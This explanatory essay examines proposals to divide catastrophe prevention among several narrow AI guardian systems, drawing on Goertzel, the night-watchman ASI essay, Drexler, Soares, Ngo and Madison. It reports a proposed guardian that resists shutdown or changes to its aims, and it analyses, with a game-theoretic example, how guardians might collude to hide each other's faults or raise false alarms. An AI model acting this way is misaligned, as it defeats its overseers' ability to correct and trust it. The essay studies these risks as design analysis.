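# Dividing Catastrophe Prevention Among Separate Narrow AI Systems

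## What would it mean to divide catastrophe prevention among narrow AI systems?

Some writers on the dangers of advanced technology have proposed using a powerful AI system to watch for events that could kill millions of people or end civilisation, and to stop them in time. Such events include an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or the release of an AI that nobody can control. A guardian system is an AI system whose job is to prevent one or more kinds of catastrophe. Its mandate is what people have authorised it to watch, decide and do.

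Most of the proposals give the whole job to one system, which would then hold an alarming amount of power. A later variant, best understood as a reaction to that idea, divides the job among several narrow systems with no common objective. One might track the computing hardware that dangerous AI would need, another might screen orders for synthetic DNA, and another might respond to attacks already under way. Formally, none of them would have overall control. But they may have to share data, run on copies of one model or take orders from one office, which would make it less clear how much the arrangement divides power.

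### The AI Nanny and its smaller relatives

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave the single guardian its best-known name, the "AI Nanny". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that humanity should probably try to build a temporary guardian to buy time. His argument has five premises: (1) nobody can halt the advance of technology; (2) that advance lets people do more and more damage with less and less money and skill; (3) human institutions find it ever harder to keep watch; (4) a limited guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely remake the world; and (5) a very long or permanent brake on technology would be undesirable, which is a value judgment.

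The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge force of robots, and have links to factories, cars and buildings. Goertzel did write restraints into its goals. It must not rewrite those goals or rapidly raise its own intelligence, it must avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and within 200 years it must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. But its goals also include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. Each added goal widens the range of technologies it could block under that last instruction. If it only had to stop pandemics, it could block very little, but if it also had to end scarcity, it could use the instruction against a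 good part of the economy.

Goertzel accepted that installing the Nanny would take either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without anyone's permission. He also accepted that programmers might specify its goals badly. He saw no perfect solution to this problem, and thought the best available remedy was to give the Nanny a further goal of staying open to the suggestion that it has misread the others. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a permanent Nanny, which could prevent the Singularity, the runaway acceleration of technology that some futurists expect from AI.

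*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) repeats an earlier objection from Muehlhauser and Salamon that making the Nanny safe would first require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. The paper sorts possible Nannies into four levels, and only the highest is Goertzel's superhuman mind. The lowest is a distributed surveillance system with just enough intelligence to enforce a ban on self-improving AI. The second relies mainly on a vast store of data and ready-made models, and has little ability to reason through new problems. The third is "AI police", a network of narrow AIs that together keep dangerous systems from appearing.

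These versions are easier to control because they are less intelligent, but Turchin and colleagues concede that this does not solve the political problem of how they would come to police the whole world. A Nanny must either take power or emerge from a peaceful merging of many systems, and they see dangers both ways. One route they consider is through a superpower, because even a narrow AI that calculates nuclear war scenarios might give an existing nuclear state a decisive advantage.

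The AI police are an early form of the divided guardian, although the paper does not explain how they would share the work. It describes in more detail a looser arrangement in which many AIs watch and balance each other, much as an immune system restrains a cancerous cell. One version starts from AI teams that openly exchange data and results. Turchin and colleagues write that such a network "may somehow evolve in the direction of an AI Nanny", perhaps one with many distributed nodes. It might also reach unanimous decisions and so amount to a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. The paper mentions this only in passing and does not explain how it would happen. It also does not treat the outcome as a fault, although it would be one for anyone who divides a guardian to keep its power small.

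### The night watchman's list of duties

A more recent online essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, directly raises the possibility of division. The name combines ASI (artificial superintelligence) with the night-watchman state, an idea in political theory that Robert Nozick made popular, in which government only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. The essay applies this idea to world politics. A leading country or a coalition, perhaps the United States and China under a treaty, would build a superintelligence with the narrow task of keeping the peace. The proposal assumes that engineers have by then more or less solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

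The watchman's first task is to stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterror, leaving ordinary murders to the police. For this, it must observe the world as unobtrusively as it can. It must also stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, either by preventing the training run or by auditing the result. It should keep improving itself so that it can safely let other people's AI become more capable, and it might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. It should resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures fixed in advance.

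The list of things the watchman should prevent also includes premature claims to outer space. If Singapore traded something on Earth for a large part of the reachable universe and launched probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes, because nobody alive today could give informed consent to such a bargain on behalf of future people. The watchman should also prevent other kinds of permanent lock-in, such as dictatorships that AI makes unshakeable. The last item is underhanded negotiating tactics between states, such as the United States pressing Muslim countries to sign a deal by threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad.

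So a system that exists to stop invasions ends up judging the manners of diplomats. Mandate expansion, or mission creep, happens when a guardian comes to watch, decide or do more than its original mandate covers. The night watchman is not strictly an example, since the author gives it every duty at the founding. The list of duties is still useful because it sets out the steps in order, and each step is short.

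Surveillance, the control of rival AI, self-improvement and resistance to shutdown all follow from the first duty, because a peacekeeper will not keep the peace for long if it cannot see what others are doing or if somebody can overpower it. The rules on space and negotiation do not follow from that duty, and are on the list because the author thinks they are important and the peacekeeper would be able to enforce them. A narrower system would face both pressures. Its operators could extend its reach because its own task seems to require it, or because they have some other task and the system is already there.

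A mandate can also grow while its wording stays the same. The essay suggests settling disputes about what counts as keeping the peace through something like a court, or by instructing the watchman to simulate a panel of people and follow whatever they would agree on. Either method can widen the mandate one ruling at a time, without the consensus of the major powers that a formal change would need.

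Much of the essay's reassurance still depends on the claim that the watchman's role is limited. To a first approximation, the author writes, it just keeps the peace. One reader objected that the proposal "smuggles in" duties no major state would accept, and pointed out that nearly all negotiation involves using leverage over the other side. Another, who had independently arrived at a similar idea with a narrower purpose, thought that a guardian against dangerous AI and self-replicating weapons might be workable, but that general peacekeeping made everything harder.

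In another exchange under the essay, one reader imagined AI investigators that enforce only a ban on self-replicating weapons. Because operators can wipe an AI's memory after each inspection and keep only its official report, such an investigator could be allowed to search far more widely than the police. Another reader replied that nobody should trust a promise to search everywhere for only one purpose, since the power to search everywhere will tempt people to use it for others. Both had a point, because a mandate can tightly limit what an AI may do while letting it watch a vast amount.

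### Ways of splitting the job

Towards the end, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* lists some modifications, three of which divide the watchman. The first divides it by function, assigning each kind of threat to a different AI with its own goals. One guards against biological threats, another prevents the deployment of unsafe AI, and another negotiates between countries to prevent war.

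Division by stage instead assigns proposing, approving and carrying out an action to different systems, whatever the threat. The essay borrows this pattern from the three branches of the US government. One system decides what keeping the peace requires, a second checks that the action falls within the watchman's limits, and a third carries it out.

The remaining option splits the job between countries. If Washington and Beijing cannot trust a single system, each builds its own. The Chinese system might oversee the United States and its allies while the American one oversees everybody else. The essay raises the possibility that the two would clash, for example if the American system moved to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system moved to stop it from intervening. It leaves open who would settle such a conflict.

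None of the three divisions comes with much argument. Division by function gets one sentence, division by stage gets two, and the American and Chinese pair gets four, half of them about the problem it creates. The only reason given for separate systems is that they might "make more sense" in some circumstances. That is enough for a list of variations, but it means the idea of many narrow guardians entered this discussion without a design or a defence. One commenter gave a reason for division by stage, which is that training a model towards one trait can also change its other traits. A watchman would therefore probably pick up values beyond its job, and the signatories could not count on its neutrality.

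A 2026 proposal replaces narrow systems with several extremely powerful guardians of comparable ability, each responsible for the whole job of preventing catastrophe. Different organisations would build them with different designs and training methods, which is meant to make them independent of one another. The guardians would all monitor one another, and none could take a significant action without the agreement of others. The hope is that no single guardian would have to be perfectly aligned, because a catastrophe would require more than half of them to go wrong in the same direction and hide it from the rest. The proposal's author was not confident that it would work and listed several ways it might fail.

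### Three guardians

Catastrophe prevention could, for example, be divided among three guardian systems. A compute monitor tracks where advanced AI chips are and what large training runs they carry out, decides whether a run breaks an agreed limit, and can raise an alarm. A biosecurity screener compares orders for synthetic DNA with known dangerous sequences, decides which orders look suspicious, and can put them on hold. A threat responder acts once an attack has begun, for instance by cutting compromised computers off from a network. This division is mostly by function and slightly by stage, since the monitor can only report and must leave action to others.

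Parts of the first function exist in late 2026, mostly as export rules and human inspectors. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, looks for smuggled AI chips using licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and checks on foreign buyers. It misses many. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET, whose team compared five kinds of location check for chips. Only two met all the team's criteria: physical inspection, and measuring a signal's travel time between the chip and trusted servers. The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. On 12 November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it was still one of three chip-security bills that senators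 might add to the annual defence act. Four days later, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported an interim rule that tightens control of sales to third-party data centres in other countries. Location checks only establish where a chip is, and a real compute monitor would also have to determine what the chip is doing.

Biosecurity screening is further along. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that these suppliers must use software verified by a federal standards agency to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They must also check who the customer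 is and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, a gap that NTI wants Congress to close. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

In both fields, people carry out most of the response. Chip cases go to investigators and prosecutors, and flagged DNA orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A small exception is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Under the new policy, it must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use, so the software's screening result directly determines whether the job runs.

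### Five kinds of separation

Calling the three guardians separate could mean at least five things, and a design may have some of them without the others.

The systems may have separate objectives. Developers then train and score each system on its own threat, so the compute monitor's score doesn't depend on whether a pandemic happens. The systems may also have separate information. The screener can read DNA orders and customer records but not the register of chips, while the monitor can read the register but not the orders or customer records. Finally, they may have separate authority to act. The screener can hold a parcel, but only the responder can disconnect a computer, and neither the screener nor the monitor can order it to.

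It is harder to check from outside whether the guardians have separate underlying models. A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt into many specialised systems, so three guardians with different names, tasks and owners may all be built on the same one. Having separate operators means that different organisations run the guardians, each with its own staff, budget and superiors.

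The combinations matter more than the count. A security ministry could buy all three guardians from one company, and they would have separate objectives and powers but a common model and a common boss. Three agencies in three countries could run three unrelated models and feed everything they collect into one database. Both arrangements would look divided on an organisation chart. The earlier proposals are just as uneven:

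| Proposal | Objectives | Information | Authority to act | Models | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system for each threat | Separate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| One system for each stage | One overall goal | The verifier must see the plans | Separate | Not stated | Not stated |
| American and Chinese watchmen | Same goal, different territories | Not stated | Split by territory | Separate | Separate |
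| Guardians that monitor one another | Same goal | Open to mutual audit | Joint for significant actions | Separate | Separate |

Only the first proposal clearly separates objectives, and it specifies nothing else. None of the four keeps the systems' information separate, and two of them can work only if the systems see much of what the others are doing.

Each of these designs also needs a coordination layer, which is any person, rule, channel or system that passes information or settles conflicts between guardian systems. The American and Chinese watchmen need one for Taiwan. In the three-guardian world, it could be as simple as a duty officer who reads the screener's alerts and telephones the people in charge of the responder, or it could be another AI that does the same job faster. The officer sees alerts from all three systems and chooses which ones to pass on to the responder's operators,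 despite having no power to hold a parcel or disconnect a computer.

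## Why might separation keep each mandate small?

The fullest argument for dividing powerful AI into narrow parts is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), and it has little to do with guardians. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, made the argument at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when most writing on AI risk pictured one superintelligent agent pursuing its own goals. He instead pictured "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform some task on request, such as translating a text, designing a machine part or criticising another system's design. Together they could do whatever a general AI could do, including developing new services, but no single system would need a goal beyond its current task.

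The compute monitor, the biosecurity screener and the threat responder would be three such services. If the argument holds for services in general, none of them has much reason to act outside its mandate, and nothing in particular causes them to merge into one large guardian.

### Tasks that end

A bounded task has a limited purpose and limits how much time and computing power the system may use, where it may act, and what side effects it may cause. The screener's task could be to read one DNA order, spend at most a few seconds of computing on it, and answer "pass" or "hold".

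The limits matter because of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. But the idea applies to agents whose goals concern the future. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so gathering resources for next year would only waste computing time.

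Most of the night watchman's alarming duties were intermediate goals of this kind, because it had to keep the peace indefinitely. Clearing a single parcel requires none of them.

Drexler adds that making a system better at a bounded task can make it safer. A racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that did not help it go fast. Similarly, if developers penalise an AI system for the computing it uses and for any effect outside its task, stronger optimisation removes abilities the task does not need. Drexler argues that a well-optimised component would therefore have no computing time to spare for planning world domination.

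Among the three guardians, the screener fits this description well because DNA orders arrive one at a time. Developers could divide the monitor's work into separate questions, each about whether one training run breaks the limit. The responder's task is harder to bound because an attack has no fixed end and nobody can set a sensible budget in advance for stopping it. The responder fails if the budget is too small, but if its operators can raise the budget during an emergency, the task's limits depend on their decisions.

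The limits on each system can also weaken more slowly, through what Drexler calls tropisms, after the growth of plants towards light. People keep useful services running, protect them from tampering, upgrade them and give them more hardware. As a whole, the collection then appears to preserve itself and acquire resources, although no system in it has planned anything. Drexler compares this to an economy and denies that it amounts to a will. That is little reassurance about mandate expansion, because a screener that catches one real pathogen will probably get more data and a larger budget from its ministry, even if it sought neither.

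### Why three services need not add up to one agent

Many people who worry about AI assume that a group of rational systems would behave like one larger rational system. This assumption comes partly from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices under uncertainty satisfy a few consistency conditions (for instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), then some function *u* assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value of *u*. The expected value is the sum of *p(x)u(x)* over all possible outcomes *x*, where *p(x)* is the probability of *x*.

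Drexler points out that a system satisfies the conditions if it never acts, or acts only once, because it has no chance to be inconsistent. The theorem therefore allows an extremely intelligent system to have a trivial *u*. The theorem also concerns single agents, and there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several. Suppose the monitor's score counts illegal training runs detected and the screener's counts dangerous orders held. Adding the scores requires weighting runs against orders, and neither system contains such a weighting. Somebody in the coordination layer could invent one and train every guardian on the total, but that would give the guardians a common objective.

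Game theory gives a further reason. Rational agents often end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, which a single rational agent would not do. Drexler regards such failures to cooperate as useful to whoever employs the systems, since one service can propose a plan while another is rewarded for finding faults in it. A client can also question one service without the others taking part. An inspector could ask the compute monitor whether the responder is using more hardware than its operators have declared, but if the two were really one agent, that agent would be reporting on itself.

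All of this shows that a set of services could avoid behaving as one agent, but not that it will. Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services into an agent on purpose, that the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern", and that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. Whether separate AI agents coordinate in practice is a matter for experiment.

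### Knowing a great deal and doing very little

A screening system that only checked genetic sequences against a forbidden list would be easy to trust, but a disguised pathogen could easily fool it. Recognising one requires a lot of knowledge about biology, and perhaps some about laboratories and the people who work in them. A system therefore seems to need broad knowledge to be useful for preventing catastrophes.

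Drexler's counterexample is machine translation. Translating well takes some knowledge of sport, chemistry, history and human motives, and developers train translation systems on text about everything. One Google system handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than an earlier system had used for a single pair. Although its knowledge had no natural limit, its task was limited to taking in a string of text and returning another.

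A biosecurity screener could work in the same way, knowing as much biology as a good research institute but answering only "pass" or "hold". It would then be limited by what it can send out and what its answers can trigger. Drexler also describes the opposite method, which is to keep information away from a system. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its output. This suits the monitor, which does not need to see customers' DNA orders.

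The two methods protect against mandate expansion differently. An ignorant system has to be retrained, or at least given new data, before it can do a new job, while a knowledgeable one may only need a new instruction. Nobody wrote a formal definition of the translation task, which Drexler counts as an advantage. Its scope is implicit in the training examples, the scoring and the limits on resources. A lawyer might see this as a drawback, because a legislature can write down a guardian's mandate, but the limits it sets may not correspond to any boundary inside the model.

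### When would the guardians collude?

So far each system has been assumed to do its own job. Drexler also considers the worse case, in which the systems are superintelligent, none can be trusted, and any of them might join the others in deceiving people. The setting is a group of "oracles", Bostrom's term for AI systems that only answer questions. The report lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder:

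| Conditions that help systems collude | Conditions that disrupt collusion |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| The plot works even if some refuse to join | The plot fails unless all join |
| They have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories and may have opposed objectives |
| They decide repeatedly and can all observe one another's actions | Each decides once, and most actions are hidden |
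| All of them know that these conditions hold | They lack common knowledge of much that matters strategically |

Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Anyone who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems, have other systems criticise the results, and give each system only the information it needs for its question. Three permanent guardians, however, mostly belong in the left-hand column.

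There are few guardians, and a plot might need only two. Suppose the monitor and the responder both come to treat a lawful data centre as a threat. The monitor raises a false alarm and the responder cuts the centre off. The screener does not have to take part, and it has nothing to report because it reads only DNA orders. In Drexler's design, several critics examine the same answer, so one honest critic can stop a plot. Division by function here gives each guardian a different question, so none can check another's work. Keeping their information separate limits their power, but it also keeps the other guardians from noticing a plot.

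The three systems do best on diversity, since they have different tasks and different training scores. But their objectives are different, not opposed, so the screener gains nothing by catching the monitor in a mistake. Over the years they would also go through the same emergencies and joint exercises, and they may have started from the same foundation model.

Repeated interaction can give two guardians a reason to hide each other's faults, as a standard game shows. Suppose each knows of a fault in the other and can report it or keep quiet. If both keep quiet, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. In a single round, reporting gives the higher payoff whatever the other does. Now suppose that they meet indefinitely, that each values the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one, and that after any report both report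 in every later round. Permanent silence is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while reporting is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Silence is at least as good whenever *d* is 0.5 or more. Real systems may have nothing that corresponds to these payoffs, but the calculation shows why Drexler wants fixed copies without memory making "history-blind, single-move decisions", for which *d* is in effect zero.

A guardian cannot easily work without a record of the past. A screener with no record of last month's orders would miss a customer who buys a dangerous sequence in harmless-looking pieces, and a monitor has to follow a training run for weeks. Designers could keep the record in an external log that people can read, and start a fresh copy of the model for each decision. That would prevent private memories, but if the log included what the other guardians had done, every new copy would still read it.

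The last condition, that colluders know the others are in the same position, is awkward for a different reason, which is that citizens also need to know how the arrangement works to hold a guardian to account. In a democracy, the number of guardians, their mandates and the thresholds at which they act would presumably be public law and end up in the training data of later models, so any guardian trained on that data would know them too.

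Drexler does answer the extreme version of the worry, in which isolated superintelligences deduce that others like them exist and all arrive at the same plan. He argues that they would also deduce that unfamiliar competitors and judges exist, and would see that plotting was risky. This is a reasonable answer for a large and changing population of systems, but a permanent guardian reasoning the same way would correctly conclude that there were only two other guardians.

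Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), a later revision of the argument, adds a sixth pair of conditions. Collusion is easier when any two systems can communicate freely, and communication through a few limited channels disrupts it. This pair is the most relevant to guardians that share data. Three guardians have only three possible direct links, and a design could close all of them by sending every alert through the duty officer on a fixed form. However, the officer would then slow the response to any attack that moves faster than a telephone call, which would give the operators a good argument for connecting the monitor directly to the responder.

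One could redesign the three-guardian world to fit the right-hand column better. Five screeners from unrelated developers could each read every DNA order without seeing the others' answers, and any one of them could put it on hold. The screeners would then all judge the same question, as Drexler intended for critics, but there would be more false alarms. If each screener wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders, and their errors are independent, about 4.9% of harmless orders would be held.

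*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* also describes how to organise large undertakings. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other competing models, specialised agents carry out the chosen plan within a budget, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people. This divides the work by stage, with several systems at each stage. Drexler's argument therefore supports redundant division by stage better than it supports assigning one system to prevent each threat.

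### The silo dilemma and other objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects bluntly to this kind of division in a 2022 review of proposals for aligning advanced AI. Soares calls the separate services silos and expects one of two results. Either the division loses whatever makes intelligence powerful and the silos are too weak to matter, or one silo contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. A screener that only matches sequences against a list would be an example of the weak kind. One that can reason about any pathogen anyone might invent could bring back the alignment problem, depending on how much general reasoning protective work needs.

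Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays, rejects the choice between limiting capability and relying on alignment. It argues that individual systems need no limit on their capability, because trust comes from the structure around them: competitors, critics, monitors and people who make the decisions. This is a fair reply to Soares's general claim, since the argument about collusion never assumed weak systems. It helps less with the three guardians, which have no competitors or critics. If building the screener involves the whole alignment problem, the monitor and the responder will not keep the screener in check.

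Soares's second objection is that unified systems would improve so quickly that they could end the world before people working with siloed ones could save it. In his view, services avoid the central difficulty and leave it for others to face. Drexler expects that security work by advanced services could make the arrival of a dangerous agent less threatening. The compute monitor is such a service, so part of the disagreement is about whether it would be working in time.

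Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, describes a similar dilemma, reached after several conversations with Drexler. More powerful services are each harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo uses writing the critique as an example of a task that is hard to divide. It required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising that impression along the way, and it is hard to see which part of this an essay-writing service could do. Ngo also expects services that need similar abilities to merge, because one system that learns new tasks quickly is cheaper than many that need retraining.

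The part of the critique that matters most for guardians is about who or what decides which modules to use on a new problem. If an AI overseer decides, it needs a broad understanding of the world and has to follow complicated plans for as long as they take, which makes it hard to bound. If it also has goals, it can use every module beneath it to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, and that they would mainly disagree about how well a divided overseer could compete. In the three-guardian world, the overseer is the coordination layer. Its builders could leave the mandates of the monitor, the screener and the responder unchanged and still create a system that effectively holds all three.

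Ngo also expects companies to remove people for the sake of efficiency. When a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and the two AIs become a single system that decides and acts. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Like Drexler, Ngo expected services to replace people in most difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system existed, and thought a superintelligence made of services much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent.

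The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, was more sympathetic, and compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Most economists now think that firms grow only where they have reason to make something themselves instead of buying it, usually because the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or because nobody can write a satisfactory contract for it. Hanson argued that AI services should stay separate in most cases for the same reasons that firms do. Catastrophe prevention may be an exception, because the monitor and responder would need to coordinate closely in an emergency, and it would be very hard to specify in advance everything the monitor must do for the responder. Hanson also lists the fixed costs of regulation among the factors that favour large firms, and a guardian's supplier would face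 high regulatory costs.

### What general-purpose models did to the forecast

*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Developers instead built foundation models, which can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and may need only a page of instructions for a particular job. Drexler has since accepted that such models weaken one of the report's arguments, that combining so many abilities in one system would be needlessly complicated.

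The forecast was more accurate about how people would use the models. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that systems with many components have become dominant, that directing those components has become a central problem, and that most "agentic" products organise work on particular tasks. This fairly describes much of the industry, but it would also be true if a few companies supplied the model inside nearly every component.

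The racing-car argument has weakened the most. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, and that an efficient path planner would never translate. That would follow if developers trained each system separately and paid for every spare ability. But training a capable model is so expensive that it is cheaper to train one broad model and adapt it many times, and the adapted versions keep the spare abilities. The argument from translation has held up much better, since a system with very wide knowledge and a narrow assignment is now an ordinary product.

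A guardian built today would therefore probably be kept narrow by its training, instructions and permissions, rather than by a lack of other abilities. Giving the screener a second job, which would once have required building a second system, might now take an afternoon. But as *Framework for a Hypercapable World* notes, a model does not modify itself once its developers have stopped training it. Someone has to retrain the screener, rewrite its instructions or connect it to something new, and an auditor could require a signature for each change.

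## Does the separation of powers show that divided authority lasts?

An auditor who must sign every change to the screener will keep the screener's mandate small only if the auditor is in a position to refuse and has some reason to. Political writers have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, when many of them concluded that different bodies should make laws, carry them out and judge cases. The night-watchman essay copies that pattern in its three-system version. The United States has kept the arrangement for more than two centuries, so it is the obvious example for anyone who thinks divided authority can last.

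### Which powers belong apart

The French jurist Montesquieu set out the theory in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). According to the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*, it was among the books that America's founding generation cited most. James Madison explained Montesquieu's reasoning in *The Federalist 47* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed US constitution. A body that both makes and executes laws can write tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically. If a judge also makes the law, people's lives and liberty are exposed to arbitrary decisions. A judge with executive power might, in Montesquieu's words, behave "with all the violence of an oppressor".

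Critics of the proposed constitution complained that it mixed the three powers. Madison replied that Montesquieu's model was Britain, where the king could veto any law and appointed the judges, and where one house of the legislature was also the highest court of appeal. He concluded that Montesquieu did not object to the branches influencing one another, only to whoever holds the whole of one power also holding the whole of another. Madison also found that no American state's constitution kept the branches completely apart. Maryland's constitution declared that the branches ought to be "forever separate and distinct", but it let the legislature choose the head of the executive.

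These powers are stages of one process, in which some people make a rule, others apply it, and it then goes to a judge. The precedent is therefore most relevant to division by stage. Division by function looks more like having separate ministries for health and defence, which an absolute monarch could do without giving up absolute power.

A guardian can also combine several of Montesquieu's powers within its own field. The biosecurity screener judges whether a DNA order is dangerous and then holds the parcel, which makes it both judge and executive. If its operators also set the threshold for suspicion, they make the rule. Wrongly holding one parcel does limited harm, but a threat responder has the same combination of powers, with much larger consequences, if it alone decides which data centre is attacking and then disconnects it. Madison's reading would allow a partial remedy in which the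 compute monitor could veto disconnecting a data centre, like the king's veto over laws, without taking over the responder's job.

### Why written boundaries failed

In *The Federalist 48*, Madison argued that the separation of powers will not survive in practice unless each branch has some control over the others. He called written limits alone "parchment barriers" and gave two examples of their failure.

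Virginia's constitution expressly forbade any branch from exercising the powers of another. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature nevertheless decided cases that belonged to the courts, and that its direction of the executive was becoming habitual. The judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, and some also depended on it to keep their posts. The legislature could also pass any decision as an act, which the other branches then had to obey. Jefferson wrote that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one", so he didn't think it helped that many people held the power.

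Pennsylvania had a council of censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the branches of government had kept to the state constitution. It concluded that the legislature had flagrantly violated it. Legislators had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts.

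Madison thought the legislature was the most dangerous branch because it controlled the money and its powers were broad and hard to define, which made encroachment easy to disguise. The executive and the courts had narrower jobs, so an attempt to take more power would be obvious. Guardians can be judged the same way. If the screener began disconnecting computers, everyone would notice. The responder's mandate to stop attacks is much vaguer, so its operators could describe many actions as defence. Whoever allocates computing power and budgets to all three would have an advantage like the Virginia legislature's, whatever the written mandates said.

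### Ambition and the guardian with none

Madison proposed his own remedy in *The Federalist 51*. The members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members, and should not depend on the other branches for their pay. Above all, they need both the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president has a personal stake in the office's powers, and will probably use the veto to stop Congress from taking them over. Virginia had assigned different functions to its branches, but had not given the weaker ones the means or the independence to defend theirs.

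Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in any republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses chosen in different ways. He also wanted to strengthen the executive, but doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to do it, because a president might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might treacherously abuse it in a crisis. An absolute veto for the compute monitor would carry the same risks. Its operators might not dare to block the responder during a suspected attack, or might block it when its response was most needed.

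The separation of powers depends on officials who care about protecting the powers of their offices. The screener that Drexler's argument favours has no goal beyond screening the DNA order in front of it. Suppose the responder's operators start asking the screener for customer records, at first for one investigation and later every day. A president in a similar position would see a rival taking something that belonged to the presidency. The screener would hand over the records, because it wasn't trained to treat losing exclusive control of them as a loss.

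The screener's developers could reward it for keeping its authority. It would then have a reason to resist the responder, but it would have the same reason to resist a parliament that wanted to reduce its powers. It would also have a reason to seek more data and computing power to secure its position. Bounded tasks were supposed to prevent these intermediate goals. A system might not defend its boundary without a stake in its own authority, but that stake would also give it a motive to extend the boundary.

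One way around the difficulty is to rely on the ambition of the people who run the systems. The agency that runs the screener has a budget, a director with a career, and staff who do not want another agency doing their work. The director and staff can defend the agency's boundary even though the system itself has no motive to. This requires separate operators with their own funding and appointments, and several of the proposals for divided guardians do not mention operators. It also brings back the motive to expand, since the director will probably welcome a larger mandate.

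Madison assumed that officials would want more power and relied on other officials to stop them. That works best where two offices compete for the same power, as when a legislature decides a court case and so takes it away from the judges. Guardians divided by function may have very little to compete for. If the screener's agency starts collecting medical records, the compute monitor's agency loses nothing and has no particular reason to object. The patients lose something, but Madison never treated rivalry between branches as citizens' main protection. He called the government's dependence on the people the primary control on it, and the internal checks "auxiliary precautions".

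### One party in every branch

Madison expected officials to identify with their own branch. Within a few years, American politicians had formed parties, and a member of Congress could often gain more from the success of a president of the same party than from defending Congress. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that the branches check each other when different parties hold them, and largely stop when one party holds them all. The article caused controversy months before it was published, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

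When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, Congress still has what Madison called the means to resist the president, such as investigating him or refusing money, but fewer of its members have the motive.

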